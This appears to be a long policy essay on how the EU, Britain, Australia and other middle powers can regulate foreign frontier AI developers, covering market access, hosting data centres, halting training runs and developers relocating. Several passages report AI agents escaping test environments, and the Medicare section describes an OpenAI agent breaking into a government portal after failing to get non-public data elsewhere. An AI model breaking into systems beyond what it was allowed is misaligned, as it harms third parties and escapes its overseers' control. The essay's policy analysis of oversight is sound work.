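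These statements are hard to reconcile. One possible reading is that a developer that eventually sells a model in the EU has duties throughout the model's life, but the Commission enforces those duties only after a launch or an accident. Gianmarco Gori, a legal scholar at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, told Soares that there is no clear consensus. He describes the Act as product legislation, built around the moment when a company places something on the market. Benifei and three other members of the European Parliament go further, saying the current rules do not apply to research, testing or development.

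Consider what Tarnmoor could do with a model that it finishes in Norway:

- If it sells the model in Germany six months later, the Commission can ask how it assessed the risks during development.
- If staff use the model only to write code for Tarnmoor's next model, the recital probably puts it outside the Act.
- If the model escapes from a test and breaks into a Portuguese hospital, the Commission would claim jurisdiction, and Tarnmoor would contest the claim in court.
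- If Tarnmoor sells nothing in the EU, a regulator would struggle to find any ground in the Act for action against it.

Bloomberg's sources suggest the Commission could avoid the exemption by treating the hacks as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. It could then penalise the company for the poor assessment instead of for the test. No court has ruled on this theory, but it fits the wording of Article 55, which covers risks that arise from a model's development.

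Even on the Commission's reading, the AI Act gives it few powers to act before something goes wrong. A host state could require notice of a training run or place evaluators inside the company while a model is still in internal deployment. The Commission would normally learn of a model at that stage from the developer, or from an employee who uses the AI Office's whistleblower channel. An engineer in California can use this channel, but American law determines whether her employer may dismiss her for doing so.

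### Evidence, orders and withdrawal

Even when a model is on sale, the regulator still has to obtain evidence held in another country. Most of the Act's heaviest duties depend on what the developer declares about itself. The Commission can fine a company that lies to it, but it has to detect the lie first. In November, a group of campaigners, researchers and members of the European Parliament asked EU leaders to fund ways of checking these declarations, including how much compute a developer has used.

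The host state can also obstruct a foreign regulator. The US government had restricted Anthropic's Mythos model abroad, and according to Boursorama's *L'Europe peut-elle vraiment protéger ses citoyens des dérives de l'IA?*, the EU's cyber-security agency, ENISA, needed months of negotiations before it could test the model. An EU official conceded that this could happen again. Anthropic could not obey a European request for access if an American export order forbade it. The EU's right to evaluate models therefore depends in part on US permission.

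Orders are also harder to enforce abroad. The Commission can collect a fine from a developer's European subsidiary, its bank accounts in the EU or the money its European customers owe it. American courts traditionally refuse to collect other countries' fines, so the Commission can collect less from a developer with few assets in Europe. An order to restrict a model is easier to enforce than a fine, because the Commission can enforce it against the cloud companies and other businesses in Europe that supply the model.

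But such an order covers only the EU. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, considers market restriction one of the strongest tools in the Act, but told Soares that a company can say it has shut down the offending model and is using a different one. He suggests that regulators could demand limits on a model's internet access until the developer has fixed the safety problem. Those limits would apply inside the laboratory, where officials in Brussels could not check compliance for themselves.

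The developer may also withdraw its product. In spring 2023, Italy's data-protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' personal data. OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy, then restored it about four weeks later with age checks and a way to object to the use of personal data in training. The withdrawal was part of the negotiation, and Italy got much of what it wanted. But OpenAI could make these changes easily. A developer would lose much more by agreeing to delay a new model worldwide, and it would have less reason to return to a smaller market.

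A country also remains exposed to some of the danger after a developer withdraws. A developer that has stopped selling in Italy still trains models and tests agents elsewhere, and an agent that escapes can reach an Italian website as easily as before. The Italian government could no longer threaten to block the developer's sales. Control over market access is therefore a better tool against risks from products sold in the country than against accidents in a foreign laboratory.

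Liability law could cover part of this gap, because someone harmed by an escaped agent could sue whether or not the model was on sale. The EU has shelved its plans for AI liability rules. Gori points out that under the EU's existing Product Liability Directive, a manufacturer can argue that it lost control of a product against its will. Courts would have to decide whether a developer can use this defence for an agent it had isolated badly.

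### Lighter tools

Few countries have a market as large as the EU's, and some have chosen to require less of developers. South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, requires large foreign AI companies without an address in the country to name a domestic representative. This person or firm deals with the ministry on the company's safety duties. The maximum fine for ignoring the requirement is 30 million won, about 20,000 US dollars, which Tarnmoor would earn in roughly half a minute. The rule makes it easier to serve papers on a cooperative company but is unlikely to make an unwilling one comply.

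Britain has relied on voluntary testing by its AI Security Institute, and the government's 2025 memoranda of understanding with Anthropic and OpenAI are not legally binding. The results compare well with the EU's. British testers worked on Fable 5 before its launch, while ENISA spent months negotiating over Mythos. Developers benefit from the findings of the institute's skilled staff and take little risk by letting them test models, because the institute cannot fine anyone.

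The weakness is that the developer can change its mind. It can shorten the testing period, withhold a model it uses only internally or launch despite a bad result, and Britain would have no legal recourse. The host state can also interfere. Lutnick's first letter required a licence to give Fable 5 to any foreign national, which would include a British tester.

Caputo and colleagues recommend that Britain pass a law on frontier models whose influence on foreign developers would be mainly indirect. They call one form of this influence the "London Effect", after the Brussels Effect. The Brussels Effect occurs when companies follow EU rules everywhere because a separate product for Europe would cost more, or when other governments copy the rules. Britain's market is smaller, so a London Effect would have to depend more on copying. A clear British rule, tested by a respected institute, might become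 the standard that developers and other regulators adopt.

Outside emergencies, the paper also recommends that Britain accept credible assurances from foreign regulators where it can. British officials would then not have to repeat tests that the Americans had already done properly, but Britain would depend on American testing. That dependence was more comfortable when the paper came out in December 2024 than after June 2026, when the Commerce Department restricted a model without publishing its reasons.

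Caputo and colleagues also say that the British institute's cooperative approach shows the value of making the country the best place to do business and work with regulators. Britain has Google DeepMind's researchers and many other AI specialists, many of whom could work for the institute. Its success with voluntary testing may therefore be partly due to onshoring, which makes it weaker evidence that the approach would work in countries with no AI industry to recruit from.

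### The Medicare portal incident

Australia had neither the EU's law nor a frontier developer when an OpenAI agent broke into a government website in June 2026. OpenAI had asked the agent, an internal one without the usual safeguards of a public model, to research medical spending. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), the agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then turned to a portal that publishes statistics from Medicare, the national health insurance scheme, made the server carry out the agent's instructions, and retrieved public and non-public files. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had opened patients' records.

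This happened on 18 June, or early on 19 June in Canberra. OpenAI did not notice for almost two months. Its security staff had recorded the incident by 12 August, after the Hugging Face hack prompted them to review billions of past runs. On 10 September, 29 days later, the company emailed an inbox for security reports from the public. Staff at Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, first saw the email a day and a half later and confirmed the flaw on 15 September. The Prime Minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute heard of it nine days after the email was sent.

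Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, flew to Sydney and apologised to a parliamentary inquiry on 6 October. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026) reports that Sam Altman, the chief executive, declined to appear. The company admitted that its initial responses fell short, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* (2026).

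If OpenAI had been based in Australia and trained its models there, some of these steps might have gone differently.

| Date in 2026 | Event | What hosting might have changed |
|---|---|---|
| 18 June | The agent enters the portal | Inspectors could have checked beforehand how OpenAI isolates its agents, if a law told them to |
| 12 August | OpenAI has a record of the breach | Officials with access to the logs might have found it sooner, if they had known what to look for |
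| 10 September | OpenAI emails a public inbox | Embedded officials or a whistleblower might have raised the alarm in August |
| About 19 September | The Prime Minister's office hears of it | Nothing, because the delay was inside the Australian government |
| 6 October | Kwon testifies and Altman declines | Parliament could have summoned Altman |

Most entries in the last column depend on a law or on officials in the right place. The United States hosts OpenAI, and Punto Informatico lists American sites among those attacked by escaped agents. Hosting the company did not lead the US government to prevent the tests from going wrong. Hosting would have given Australia a chance to set rules for OpenAI's laboratories, but its government would still have had to write those rules and pay for inspectors.

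The clearest gain from hosting OpenAI would have been at the hearing. A host country's parliament can summon an executive who lives there and punish a refusal, but an Australian committee cannot compel an American in California to attend. It is doubtful that this power would have added much, since Kwon, a senior executive, answered the committee's questions and promised changes. Australian officials might also have learned more from OpenAI's logs, which a host could have seized, than from its chief executive.

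The 29 days between OpenAI's discovery and its email are a better case for market-access regulation. A law could require any developer with Australian customers, wherever it is based, to report a breach to a named official within, say, three days or face a fine. Kwon told the committee that OpenAI would support mandatory disclosure because it would set clear expectations. Since the breach, the company has begun monitoring its models in real time during tests. KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* reports that this allowed OpenAI to warn New South Wales of another hack within 48 hours.

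A duty to report does not guarantee that a company will report, though. OpenAI failed to submit a report that the AI Act required about an incident in May, when its models left their test environment and interacted with RubyGems, a site for software developers. A company also cannot report a breach it has not noticed, so a deadline would not have helped in the first 55 days after the Medicare breach. A regulator would have needed to require live monitoring and check that the company was doing it. A market-access law can require monitoring, but checking is easier for a government whose inspectors can visit the company.

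Australia may legislate in 2027. Its government was also keen for American AI companies to invest there, and OpenAI knew this when it sent Kwon to Sydney. The company's wish to repair relations is consistent with Egan's view that developers cooperate while they hope to build, but equally with fear of new regulation or bad publicity. The hearing does not show which mattered most.

### Leicht's case against pressure from outside

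Anton Leicht, who writes about AI and geopolitics, argues in *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong* that countries without frontier developers should largely stop trying to influence how Americans build their models. He was writing before the Commission's enforcement powers began. He rejects the distinction between regulating a product and regulating its development, because a developer cannot afford to build an entirely separate model for Europe. In his view, a European condition of sale therefore becomes a rule about how Americans train their models, and he expects Washington to see it that way and resist.

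A developer can comply with the EU AI Act as long as it requires mostly paperwork. If the Commission demanded something expensive, Leicht predicts, the developer would enlist the US administration, and the Commission would give way for fear of retaliation. The transparency rules that remain may add little to California's own law, SB 53. Leicht accepts that the safety and security part of the EU's code of practice is an effective tool, but he doubts whether anyone will be able to enforce it against serious opposition.

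He also argues that this kind of influence weakens over time. The EU's data-protection rules took hold while few politicians elsewhere were paying attention, and companies had built their compliance systems around them before opposition grew. AI is now a leading political issue, and the American government watches closely for foreign rules that affect its companies. "The heyday of governing the US from outside its borders is over," he writes. He would rather middle powers, meaning influential countries other than the United States and China, focused on defences against misuse and on their own economies.

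Events since August give him some support. For four months, the Commission has used only the weakest of its powers. Bloomberg expects formal proceedings to raise tensions with President Trump, who accuses the EU of using its technology laws against American firms.

But the Commission has recently imposed costly rules on an American company despite such threats. In July 2026 it fined Google 890 million euros under another law, the Digital Markets Act, and in September Google stopped favouring its other services in its search results. A fine under the AI Act could be that large only if the developer had a turnover of nearly 30 billion euros. The precedent is imperfect, because Google can show Europeans different search results, while a developer cannot easily retrain a model for them. Still, it shows that European enforcement remains possible under American pressure. American politics may also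 change. The Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November, partly because voters were worried about AI and data centres.

A stronger reply is that Leicht sets the wrong test for most of these rules. He asks whether a middle power can change the course of frontier development, and it probably cannot. But in August 2026, Australia only needed OpenAI to talk to it. A duty to report incidents, a named contact and a right to ask questions would burden a developer so little that it has no good reason to fight them in Washington. OpenAI and Anthropic have already answered the Commission's questions, and OpenAI has told Australia that it would support mandatory disclosure.

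Leicht's argument is most convincing against demands that would delay a training run, limit internal deployment or stop a model from being built. A developer would resist these demands hardest, and a foreign regulator would be least able to check compliance with them. If the Commission opens its cases against OpenAI and Anthropic, they should make it clearer whether the EU can enforce even middle-range demands, such as an order to isolate test agents properly.

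## Does hosting the data centre give control over the model?

Market-access rules are least effective at controlling training in another country. A government that wants more power over training, but cannot persuade a developer to move its headquarters, can offer to host some of the developer's computing. The host provides land, electricity and permits, and the developer or a cloud company pays for the chips. The host's inspectors can then reach the site easily, whereas European Commission officials would have to travel to California to inspect a data centre there. But other governments may also have authority over the site, and the developer can keep copies of the model elsewhere.

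### Who else can give orders at the site

Suppose an American cloud company operates the Norwegian data centre where Tarnmoor trains its model. Norway has authority over the building, Canada over Tarnmoor and the United States over the operator. Under the CLOUD Act, American investigators could make the operator hand over data it stores in Norway. The United States could also use export controls to stop new chips from reaching the site. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* points out that orders to an operator, unlike export controls, can restrict the use of chips already installed abroad.

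Norway could tell the operator to ignore an American order, but the operator would then have to break either Norwegian or American law. Merchant (2026) considers the same conflict in Australia in *Sovereignty through managed dependence*, a report for the United States Studies Centre in Sydney. Contracts and Australian law would give the government real means to resist an American order, but would not guarantee success.

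*How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* estimates how often foreign companies operate data centres. The researchers asked Perplexity, an AI-assisted search engine, the same question about computing projects in each of 193 countries. They checked the sources by hand, searched again where Perplexity found nothing, and identified 775 existing and planned projects in 123 countries, excluding the United States. They counted a company as an operator if it ran the site or provided cloud services there. Chip counts are public for only a few projects, so the researchers used investment to approximate computing power.

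| Operator | Share of projects | Share of investment | Share of investment in AI projects |
|---|---|---|---|
| American | 18% | 48% | 56% |
| Chinese | 8% | 5% | 0% |
| Domestic | 10% | 11% | 19% |
| Other foreign | 12% | 0% | 0% |
| Unknown | 53% | 36% | 25% |

American companies operated only about 140 of the projects, but these accounted for almost half of the $360 billion in the dataset. Most of the projects operated by Chinese companies, measured by value, were in China.

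The main weakness of these figures is the large unknown share, which arises partly because planned sites often have no announced operator. Where the operator is known, American companies account for about three-quarters of the investment, so 48 per cent may understate their share. The researchers also stopped collecting data in the third quarter of 2024, before the Gulf agreements of May 2025 and the spending boom that followed.

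The paper then estimates how much of the world's computing power the United States could claim authority over. It starts from an outside estimate that 54 per cent of capacity is on American soil and adds the American-operated share of the rest:

0.54 + (0.46 × 0.48) ≈ 0.76

This 76 per cent is a rough measure of legal claims. The US government would probably have to negotiate with the host governments to act on those claims abroad.

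Australia has several sites of this kind. Amazon's cloud company will operate a A$2 billion computing system, due in 2027, for the government's top-secret data. Merchant notes that Australia has no fallback for data at that level of secrecy. OpenAI has a A$7 billion partnership with NEXTDC, an Australian company that owns the data centre, but Microsoft's cloud will deliver OpenAI's models. Owning the building gives NEXTDC no say over the model's weights, and OpenAI can run the same model from another country.

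### Australia's argument for hosting training

Australia has plenty of land and sunshine and a close alliance with the United States, but no frontier developer. The Strategist's *Stability, alliances and renewables* (2025), published by the Australian Strategic Policy Institute (ASPI), a Canberra think tank, argued cautiously for hosting. It expected Australia to gain "at least some strategic leverage" over AI safety by placing conditions on how companies use the sites and helping to set international standards. After the US government suspended foreign access to Fable 5 in June 2026, The Strategist recommended hosting training centres to protect against similar orders by making the two countries equally dependent on each other.

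In his interview with Egan, Walker set out three purposes for hosting: access to frontier models, computing for essential services and influence over safety. Each purpose places different requirements on a data centre.

Egan wants Australia to host training as a way to secure access to the models. In the deal she outlined to Walker, a developer would guarantee Australians access to its best models, set aside a small part of its computing for public research and work closely with the country's AI Safety Institute. If the developer failed to provide access, it could face a large financial penalty or lose the site's electricity supply.

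She prefers training compute because inference compute is easier for a developer to replace. If Australia closed a site that only answered users' questions, the developer could send the questions to Japan, and users would barely notice the delay. Developers prefer to train in only one or two countries. Once a developer has paid for several gigawatts of power and equipment in a country, leaving is expensive, and it will usually do better to expand there. The investment figures support her on inference, because they show that a developer unhappy with Australia would have plenty of alternatives. Merchant counts commitments from large American cloud companies of US$16.5 billion in Australia, $18.1 billion in Japan and $36.2 billion in India.

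Leicht has favoured inference. According to Egan, he thinks countries should build the capacity to run models and trade it for guaranteed access, because where a developer trained a model matters little to users. She adds that he has recently become more interested in training compute too.

Keeping essential services running requires some inference compute in the country, but not much. Walker suggested to Egan that this need is therefore a weak argument for a huge industry. Egan replied that the machines would be most useful with a frontier model on them, so the government would still need a developer's permission to keep a copy of the weights in Australia. The United States has a precedent in El Capitan, a supercomputer at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory that holds a copy of an OpenAI model for classified work. Even a local copy gives limited independence. Merchant points out that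 it falls behind as the frontier advances, and that each new version requires the developer's agreement again.

Influence over safety is the purpose that matters most for regulation. Egan wants the developer's contract to provide for incident reports, a role in testing and information about internal models. She also wants Australia to have access to the developer's leading researchers. She expects the main early benefit to be knowledge, because officials who understand frontier development can write better rules later.

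Little of this depends on having the machines nearby. An engineer in San Francisco can send the same incident report to Canberra whether the model trained in Texas or Queensland. Egan argues that the data centre gives the developer a reason to send it. There is some evidence that an ordinary data-centre investment is not reason enough, since OpenAI already had its partnership with NEXTDC when it took 29 days to report the Medicare breach. Egan could fairly answer that the NEXTDC site was for running models, and that a company with half its training compute in Australia would have been more careful.

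### What a halt would cost the developer

A host can also threaten to stop a training run. Suppose Australia hosts 30 per cent of a developer's training compute and orders a halt when the run has 30 days of work left. If the developer can move the work, the run continues at 70 per cent of its former speed and takes about 43 days (30 ÷ 0.7) to finish, a delay of about 13 days.

The delay grows with the host's share and shrinks with any spare capacity elsewhere. Let W be the days of work left at full speed, h the host's share and s the spare capacity in other countries, with h and s both measured as fractions of the developer's original training compute. The time to finish is then:

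T = W / (1 − h + s)

If s is as large as h, the developer replaces everything it lost and there is no delay. For 30 days of remaining work, the results are:

| Host's share | No spare capacity | 10% spare | 30% spare |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 33 days | 30 days | 30 days |
| 30% | 43 days | 38 days | 30 days |
| 50% | 60 days | 50 days | 38 days |
| 80% | 150 days | 100 days | 60 days |
| 100% | Until the host lifts the order | 300 days | 100 days |

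A host therefore needs a very large share before a halt becomes more than an inconvenience. Egan told Walker that hosting half of Anthropic's or OpenAI's training compute would be very valuable. In this example, half would double the time left, provided that the developer had nothing in reserve. But the interview cites an estimate that OpenAI will use about six gigawatts for training in 2027. Half of that would be about twice Australia's entire data-centre capacity, which is about 1.5 gigawatts.

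The example also assumes that the developer was using all its training compute on this one run. A real developer has other experiments under way, and could delay them to free chips for the important run. It could also use chips that normally serve customers. Suppose 40 per cent of its total computing goes to training and 60 per cent to serving users. The site in Australia is then 12 per cent of the total, which the developer could replace with a fifth of the chips that serve users. It would lose revenue, and some of those chips might be poorly suited to training, because Egan says chips for training and chips for serving users are becoming less alike. The worldwide chip shortage would also help the host by making replacements harder to rent.

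The delay also depends on whether the developer has a recent copy of the half-trained model outside Australia. Developers save the weights at intervals during a run so that they can restart after a fault. If the latest copy outside Australia is five days old, the developer has 35 days of full-speed work left, which would take 50 days on the remaining 70 per cent. If there is no copy outside and the police seize the site, the developer has to start again, and a run that takes 90 days at full speed would take 129. A developer that expected trouble would send a copy abroad every day. Australia could make it illegal to take unfinished weights out of the country, but a developer that knew about such a law might never build there.

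The host's share of a developer's training compute can also fall quickly. Egan says the world's stock of AI computing more than triples each year. If a developer tripled its training compute and built nothing new in Australia, a 50 per cent share would fall to about 17 per cent in a year. A halt would then extend 30 days of work to 36. Egan argues that developers prefer to expand their existing sites. That may be true for a host with fast permits and cheap power, but probably not for one that has just ordered a halt.

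Officials with a specific worry could still use a 13-day delay to test the unfinished model or persuade the developer's home government to step in. But that is less control than Washington had over Fable 5, which it kept offline in every country for 18 days because its order bound the company.

Walker also suggested that Washington might retaliate in some other area if Australia shut off a site to enforce its contract. Egan agreed that this was a real concern. She compared Australia with the Netherlands, home of ASML, which makes machines that produce the most advanced chips. If the Dutch withheld the machines to extract concessions, she expects a trade war that the United States would probably win. She therefore wants Australia to use its position gently. A developer with a large site in Australia would argue for Australian access in Washington, and officials there would find it harder to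 overlook a country they relied on.

The Fable 5 order is a reason to doubt that a company's lobbying can achieve much. Anthropic had paying customers around the world and good reason to argue for them, yet the first exemption it obtained, after two weeks, covered only approved American organisations and their staff. A large training site in Australia would have given Anthropic another argument for including the country, but the company would still have had to obey the US government's order or break American law. An Australian court would then have had to decide whether to penalise the company for obeying.

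Merchant rejects threats altogether, arguing that Washington values a close ally's assets because it trusts that ally, so a threat to withhold them would destroy their value. Merchant applies this to training in particular, because dangerous capabilities can emerge during a run and the United States must be confident that the host will protect the site and will not use its jurisdiction against American interests. Merchant cites Pine Gap, the joint intelligence base in the Australian desert, as evidence that Australia can be trusted. This may well persuade American companies to come, but Australia would then attract training sites partly by reassuring Washington that it would not use the powers that hosting gives a regulator.

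### Bargaining before construction

A government can bargain more easily before the developer builds the data centre, when it can refuse a permit without seizing anything. In Open Forum's *In search of sovereign AI capability*, David Wroe of ASPI suggests using foreign-investment approvals, which every large American project would need. Approval could depend on reasonable Australian access to the models trained in the data centre, and on computing capacity reserved for Australian research. Wroe hopes the reserved capacity would also give Australia the option of building its own models if relations with Washington deteriorated.

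Merchant proposes giving cloud companies planning permission and grid connections in return for commitments on how much capacity they provide for sensitive Australian uses, at what price and for how long. This bargain covers the computers but not the models that run on them, which the cloud companies usually do not own. Merchant therefore also recommends separate agreements with the developers, and a treaty-like deal with Washington that exempts Australia from export controls on frontier models. Of the three arrangements, only the deal with Washington would help against another order like the one on Fable 5.

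Australia has signed a memorandum of understanding with Anthropic. According to Merchant, it covers cooperation on safety, the sharing of economic data and forecasts of how much infrastructure Anthropic will need. Australia got these terms without hosting a frontier training site, which fits Egan's view that developers cooperate while they hope to build. But Merchant considers Britain's memoranda with Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI stronger, because each commits the developer to deploying AI within government. Merchant also thinks Britain's land is too scarce and its electricity too expensive for frontier training sites. Britain must therefore have obtained the better terms for reasons other than the prospect of hosting, and the skill of its AI Security Institute is a likely one.

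The developers have demands of their own, including on copyright. Training a model involves copying enormous amounts of text, and Australian copyright law has no broad exception for it. The Strategist explains that developers are less concerned about the price of a licence than about how buying one would affect their legal position in the United States. There they rely on fair use, which depends partly on whether their copying damages a market for licences. If a developer paid for a licence in Australia, American rights holders could cite the payment as proof that such a market exists. Egan calls copyright a red line for the companies. Walker suggested to her, more cynically, that a company worth around $2 trillion could afford to pay and may be exaggerating. Neither of them knew of anyone who had done the calculations.

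Stanciuc's *Australia AI copyright fight* (2026) reports that AI companies, including Anthropic, have offered billions in data-centre investment in exchange for an exception to copyright law, and that the governing party is divided over it. OpenAI's Ann O'Leary has said that the company could not build a training centre under current rules. International Business Times' *Australia Weighs the AI Copyright Exemption Britain Scrapped* (2026) reports that officials put two options to rights holders in September. Both would allow training on online material unless the owner opted out. Companies would pay a central body or royalty-collecting groups under one option, and would have to reach only a set number of deals under the other.

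So a government that wants to attach conditions to a permit may first have to change its law to attract an applicant. Its rivals include Canada, Japan and Norway. Egan mentions that companies could instead move more of their inference abroad and use the capacity this frees in the United States for training. Any host would find that alternative hard to beat. The Strategist concedes that "Australia needs AI companies more than AI companies need Australia."

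### Australia's planned standards

In July 2026 the Australian government announced a national framework for large data centres and AI training, with legislation due in early 2027. The Prime Minister of Australia's *AI in Australia's interests* is mostly about electricity and water. Large data centres would have to underwrite new power supplies, pay the full cost of their grid connections and cut their consumption when the grid needs it. The government set up an Office of AI to draft the law. According to the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Office of AI*, it is also tasked with unlocking AI training in Australia, so the same office is writing the rules for training sites and trying to attract them.

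The part on training took longer to become clear. State and federal leaders backed the plan in August, including conditions "associated with delivering AI training", but the law firm Clayton Utz wrote in *Nine governments, one rulebook* (2026) that it could not tell what these were. A public consultation then ran until 9 October. International Business Times' *Australia Moves to Legislate Mandatory AI Infrastructure Standards* (2026) reports that it covered data centres of 30 megawatts or more and companies that train advanced models in Australia. Those companies would have to meet minimum safety and security standards and report certain incidents to the federal government.

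Rules for local training would not have covered the Medicare breach. On 10 November, after the breach had become public, the government announced safety duties for every frontier AI company that wishes to operate in Australia. According to Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026), a company would have to secure its models during development and use, manage serious risks, allow independent evaluation and notify the government of incidents rapidly. A new regulator would enforce these duties with "significant penalties". Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* adds that the AI Safety Institute would carry out the evaluations. There is no draft bill yet, and the government has not said which models the duties would cover or when they would begin.

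The government also accepted a proposal to consider a new criminal offence. *Australia to set up AI safety regulator with powers to penalise companies* (Mayger, 2026) describes it as a "failure to prevent" offence, which would apply to a company whose model causes harm that the company did not take reasonable steps to prevent.

Australia has therefore chosen market-access regulation for its main safety duties while still trying to attract training sites. Egan's claim that Australian rules have no effect without hosting will look too strong if the law passes and developers obey it, but will prove right if they ignore it or keep their best models out of the country.

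A parliamentary committee has since proposed ways for Australia to benefit more from hosting. Piper Alderman's *Australia's AI Inquiry* (2026) summarises the 46 recommendations in the committee's final report, which the government does not have to follow. Under these recommendations, government agencies would get early access to frontier models trained in Australia. Large data centres would need a licence, and the government would consider whether major projects should reserve some computing capacity for public-interest uses.

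The committee also wants independent evaluators inside the laboratories, with "employee-like access" to systems and activities. A developer that trains abroad could satisfy this through the international network of AI safety institutes. Australia would then often rely on American or British evaluators, whose governments might have reasons to withhold the findings.

The two law-firm summaries describe no power to halt a training run on safety grounds, either in the government's list of duties or in the committee's recommendations. The planned electricity rules would come closest in practice, since they could force a data centre to cut its power use, but only to protect the grid.

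### What inspectors could do at the site

Inspectors at a training site could count the chips, measure the electricity and check whether a thief could reach the weights. Australia already has some of these powers. It treats data centres as critical infrastructure, and Merchant notes that operators must report security incidents and that the government can intervene in serious ones. Inspectors would find it harder to tell what the chips were doing. Egan told Walker that some chips can already produce trustworthy evidence of certain facts about their work, but that ways to prove whether a data centre is training a model or only running one are still at an early stage.

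A data centre also gives the host government something valuable to seize if a developer does not pay a fine. This works best when the developer owns the chips, because seizing rented chips would mostly punish the cloud company that owns them.

None of this would give inspectors a say in how the developer designs the model. They could not require different training data or an added safeguard unless the developer had agreed to this in return for its permit. They could not stop a release either, because the developer could launch the model from a copy of the weights abroad. The host can ban sales within its borders, but any country can do that without hosting a data centre.

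The clusters that Egan imagines would stand in remote parts of Australia, where an evaluator would mostly meet technicians and security guards, while the people who designed the model worked in California. Egan expects that training sites would lead some of the Australians among the world's best AI researchers to move home. But the government could question the people who made the decisions, and protect any who reported a problem, only if the developer also opened a research office in Australia.

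## Can developers be attracted, or kept from leaving?

A research office would give Australian officials people to question, but the developer could later close it. It could also close a training site or headquarters, though that would cost more. If a developer can easily move whatever a government regulates, the government may have to choose between accepting a weak rule and losing the developer. This risk is much smaller for the United States and China than for the countries that would like to host a frontier developer.

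### The three-step game

Moving an activity to another country to escape a rule is known as regulatory arbitrage. Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold, in *AI regulation*, describe it as a game with three steps:

1. A government makes a rule for what happens on its own territory, where enforcement is cheapest.
2. The company complies, or moves the activity abroad and goes on selling to the same customers.
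3. The government tolerates the move or extends its rule to cover conduct abroad.

The players may repeat these steps several times. In the end, either the government decides not to regulate, or companies comply, or some comply while others evade the rule, or companies withdraw from the market.

Google evaded EU copyright law with Google Books by scanning the books in the United States, where it could defend the copying as fair use. EU law did not apply to the scanning, even though Europeans could search the books online. An AI developer can likewise train a model outside the EU and then offer it there. The EU AI Act requires a copyright policy from every developer that sells in the EU, but Lancieri and colleagues consider it an open question whether European copyright law covers training done outside the EU.

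The US Congress, for example, took the third step when it passed the CLOUD Act. It was responding to an appeals court ruling that Microsoft did not have to give the FBI emails stored in Europe.

Moving is hard for a company that depends on large physical assets, which a government can seize, and easy for one that sells a digital service. A frontier developer fits both descriptions, because it can copy a finished model's files to another country but needs enormous data centres to make the next model. Lancieri and colleagues think evasion is relatively rare even among digital companies, partly because these companies expect governments to extend their rules.

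Other governments can also compete for developers by offering lighter rules in return for jobs and tax revenue. Ireland did this within the EU, and Luxembourg and the Netherlands matched its incentives. Suppose Norway required a safety case for every large training run, and Tarnmoor moved its next run to a country without such a rule. Norway could do little, because its authority over Tarnmoor comes from hosting the data centre, and the Norwegian market is small. Canada, where Tarnmoor has its headquarters, could extend its rules to the new site.

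### What a departing developer would have to move

Canada's advantage would disappear if Tarnmoor moved its headquarters as well. Redwood Research argues that American developers do not have this option. To escape the US government's reach completely, a developer would have to move its chips, money, intellectual property and staff, and the president already has the legal tools to stop most of that.

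| What has to move | How Washington could stop it | What might get out anyway |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | Refuse an export licence | Chips the developer already has abroad |
| Money | Freeze accounts and block transactions | The private savings of individuals |
| Weights and other intellectual property | Block the transfer and prosecute executives | Secret copies, and whatever staff remember |
| Staff | Few means of stopping them | Most people who want to go |

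The Export Administration Regulations, the main American rules on exports of sensitive technology, cover advanced AI chips. A company that ships its own chips to its own building in another country is still exporting them. The president can tighten these controls without asking Congress.

The second tool is the International Emergency Economic Powers Act. After declaring an "unusual and extraordinary threat" from abroad, the president can freeze assets or block any transaction in which a foreign country or person has an interest. Even a developer that left its chips behind would have to deal with foreign banks, landlords or officials, so the act would probably apply. Redwood Research does not think the recent court ruling against President Trump's tariffs changes this, because tariffs are taxes and a freeze is an outright restriction.

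A developer could not leave in secret. Hundreds or thousands of employees would have to know, and it would need to move millions of chips, whereas smugglers often move a few thousand at a time. If it instead abandoned everything in the United States and started again abroad, Washington could press chip makers not to supply it by threatening to cut off their access to American equipment and software. International banks that do business in the United States would also have to refuse it as a customer.

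The argument is strongest for chips and money. Weights are easier to take, because a few people with access could copy them. Redwood Research answers that a highly capable model appearing without a long training run would expose the company. Exposure might lead to arrests, but it would not recover the weights. A copied model would soon fall behind, though, if its owner had no chips to train a successor.

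A developer could more cheaply move only its headquarters and keep renting American data centres. Washington would then have to restrict remote access to the computers. Its legal power to do so is as uncertain as it was for Fable 5, but a developer that challenged the restriction and won after a year without computers would still have lost a year to its competitors.

One reason to doubt that a president would use these tools is that the Trump administration has allowed chip sales to China and supported American data centres in the Gulf. Redwood Research replies that chip sales earn money for American companies and that the government can stop them later, whereas it could hardly force a developer to come back. It compares the departure of a frontier developer to Lockheed Martin, the arms maker, announcing a move to Canada. This is a plausible guess about politics, but it is untested because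 no frontier developer has tried to leave.

### Leaving a little at a time

A developer could also leave gradually, by building its new data centres abroad. Suppose a developer with all its computing in the United States starts building only in other countries, and triples its total computing every year, which is close to Egan's figure for worldwide growth. A third of its computing would be in the United States after one year, and a ninth after two years.

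The United States briefly had a rule that would have prevented this. According to Redwood Research, the Biden administration required companies to keep at least half of their computing in the country, but the government has since rescinded the rule. Under the rule, the developer in the example could have put up to three-quarters of its first year's new chips abroad, and up to half of its new chips in each later year. The rule did not stop a company from moving its headquarters or staff. President Trump's threatened tax on data centres abroad would make building there more expensive but would not limit how much companies could build.

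A developer would not escape American law by keeping most of its computers abroad. As long as its headquarters stayed in the United States, the US government could regulate its training runs anywhere. The government could also give orders to any American company that operated the foreign sites. To escape American law, the developer would have to find foreign operators and investors before moving its headquarters.

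Redwood Research expects even a gradual departure to provoke a backlash, but admits that it found no good estimates of where each developer's computing is. A government that encourages construction abroad for diplomatic reasons may also not object to each new site. So a gradual departure over ten years is easier to imagine than a sudden one, but it would not help a developer avoid a rule that takes effect next year.

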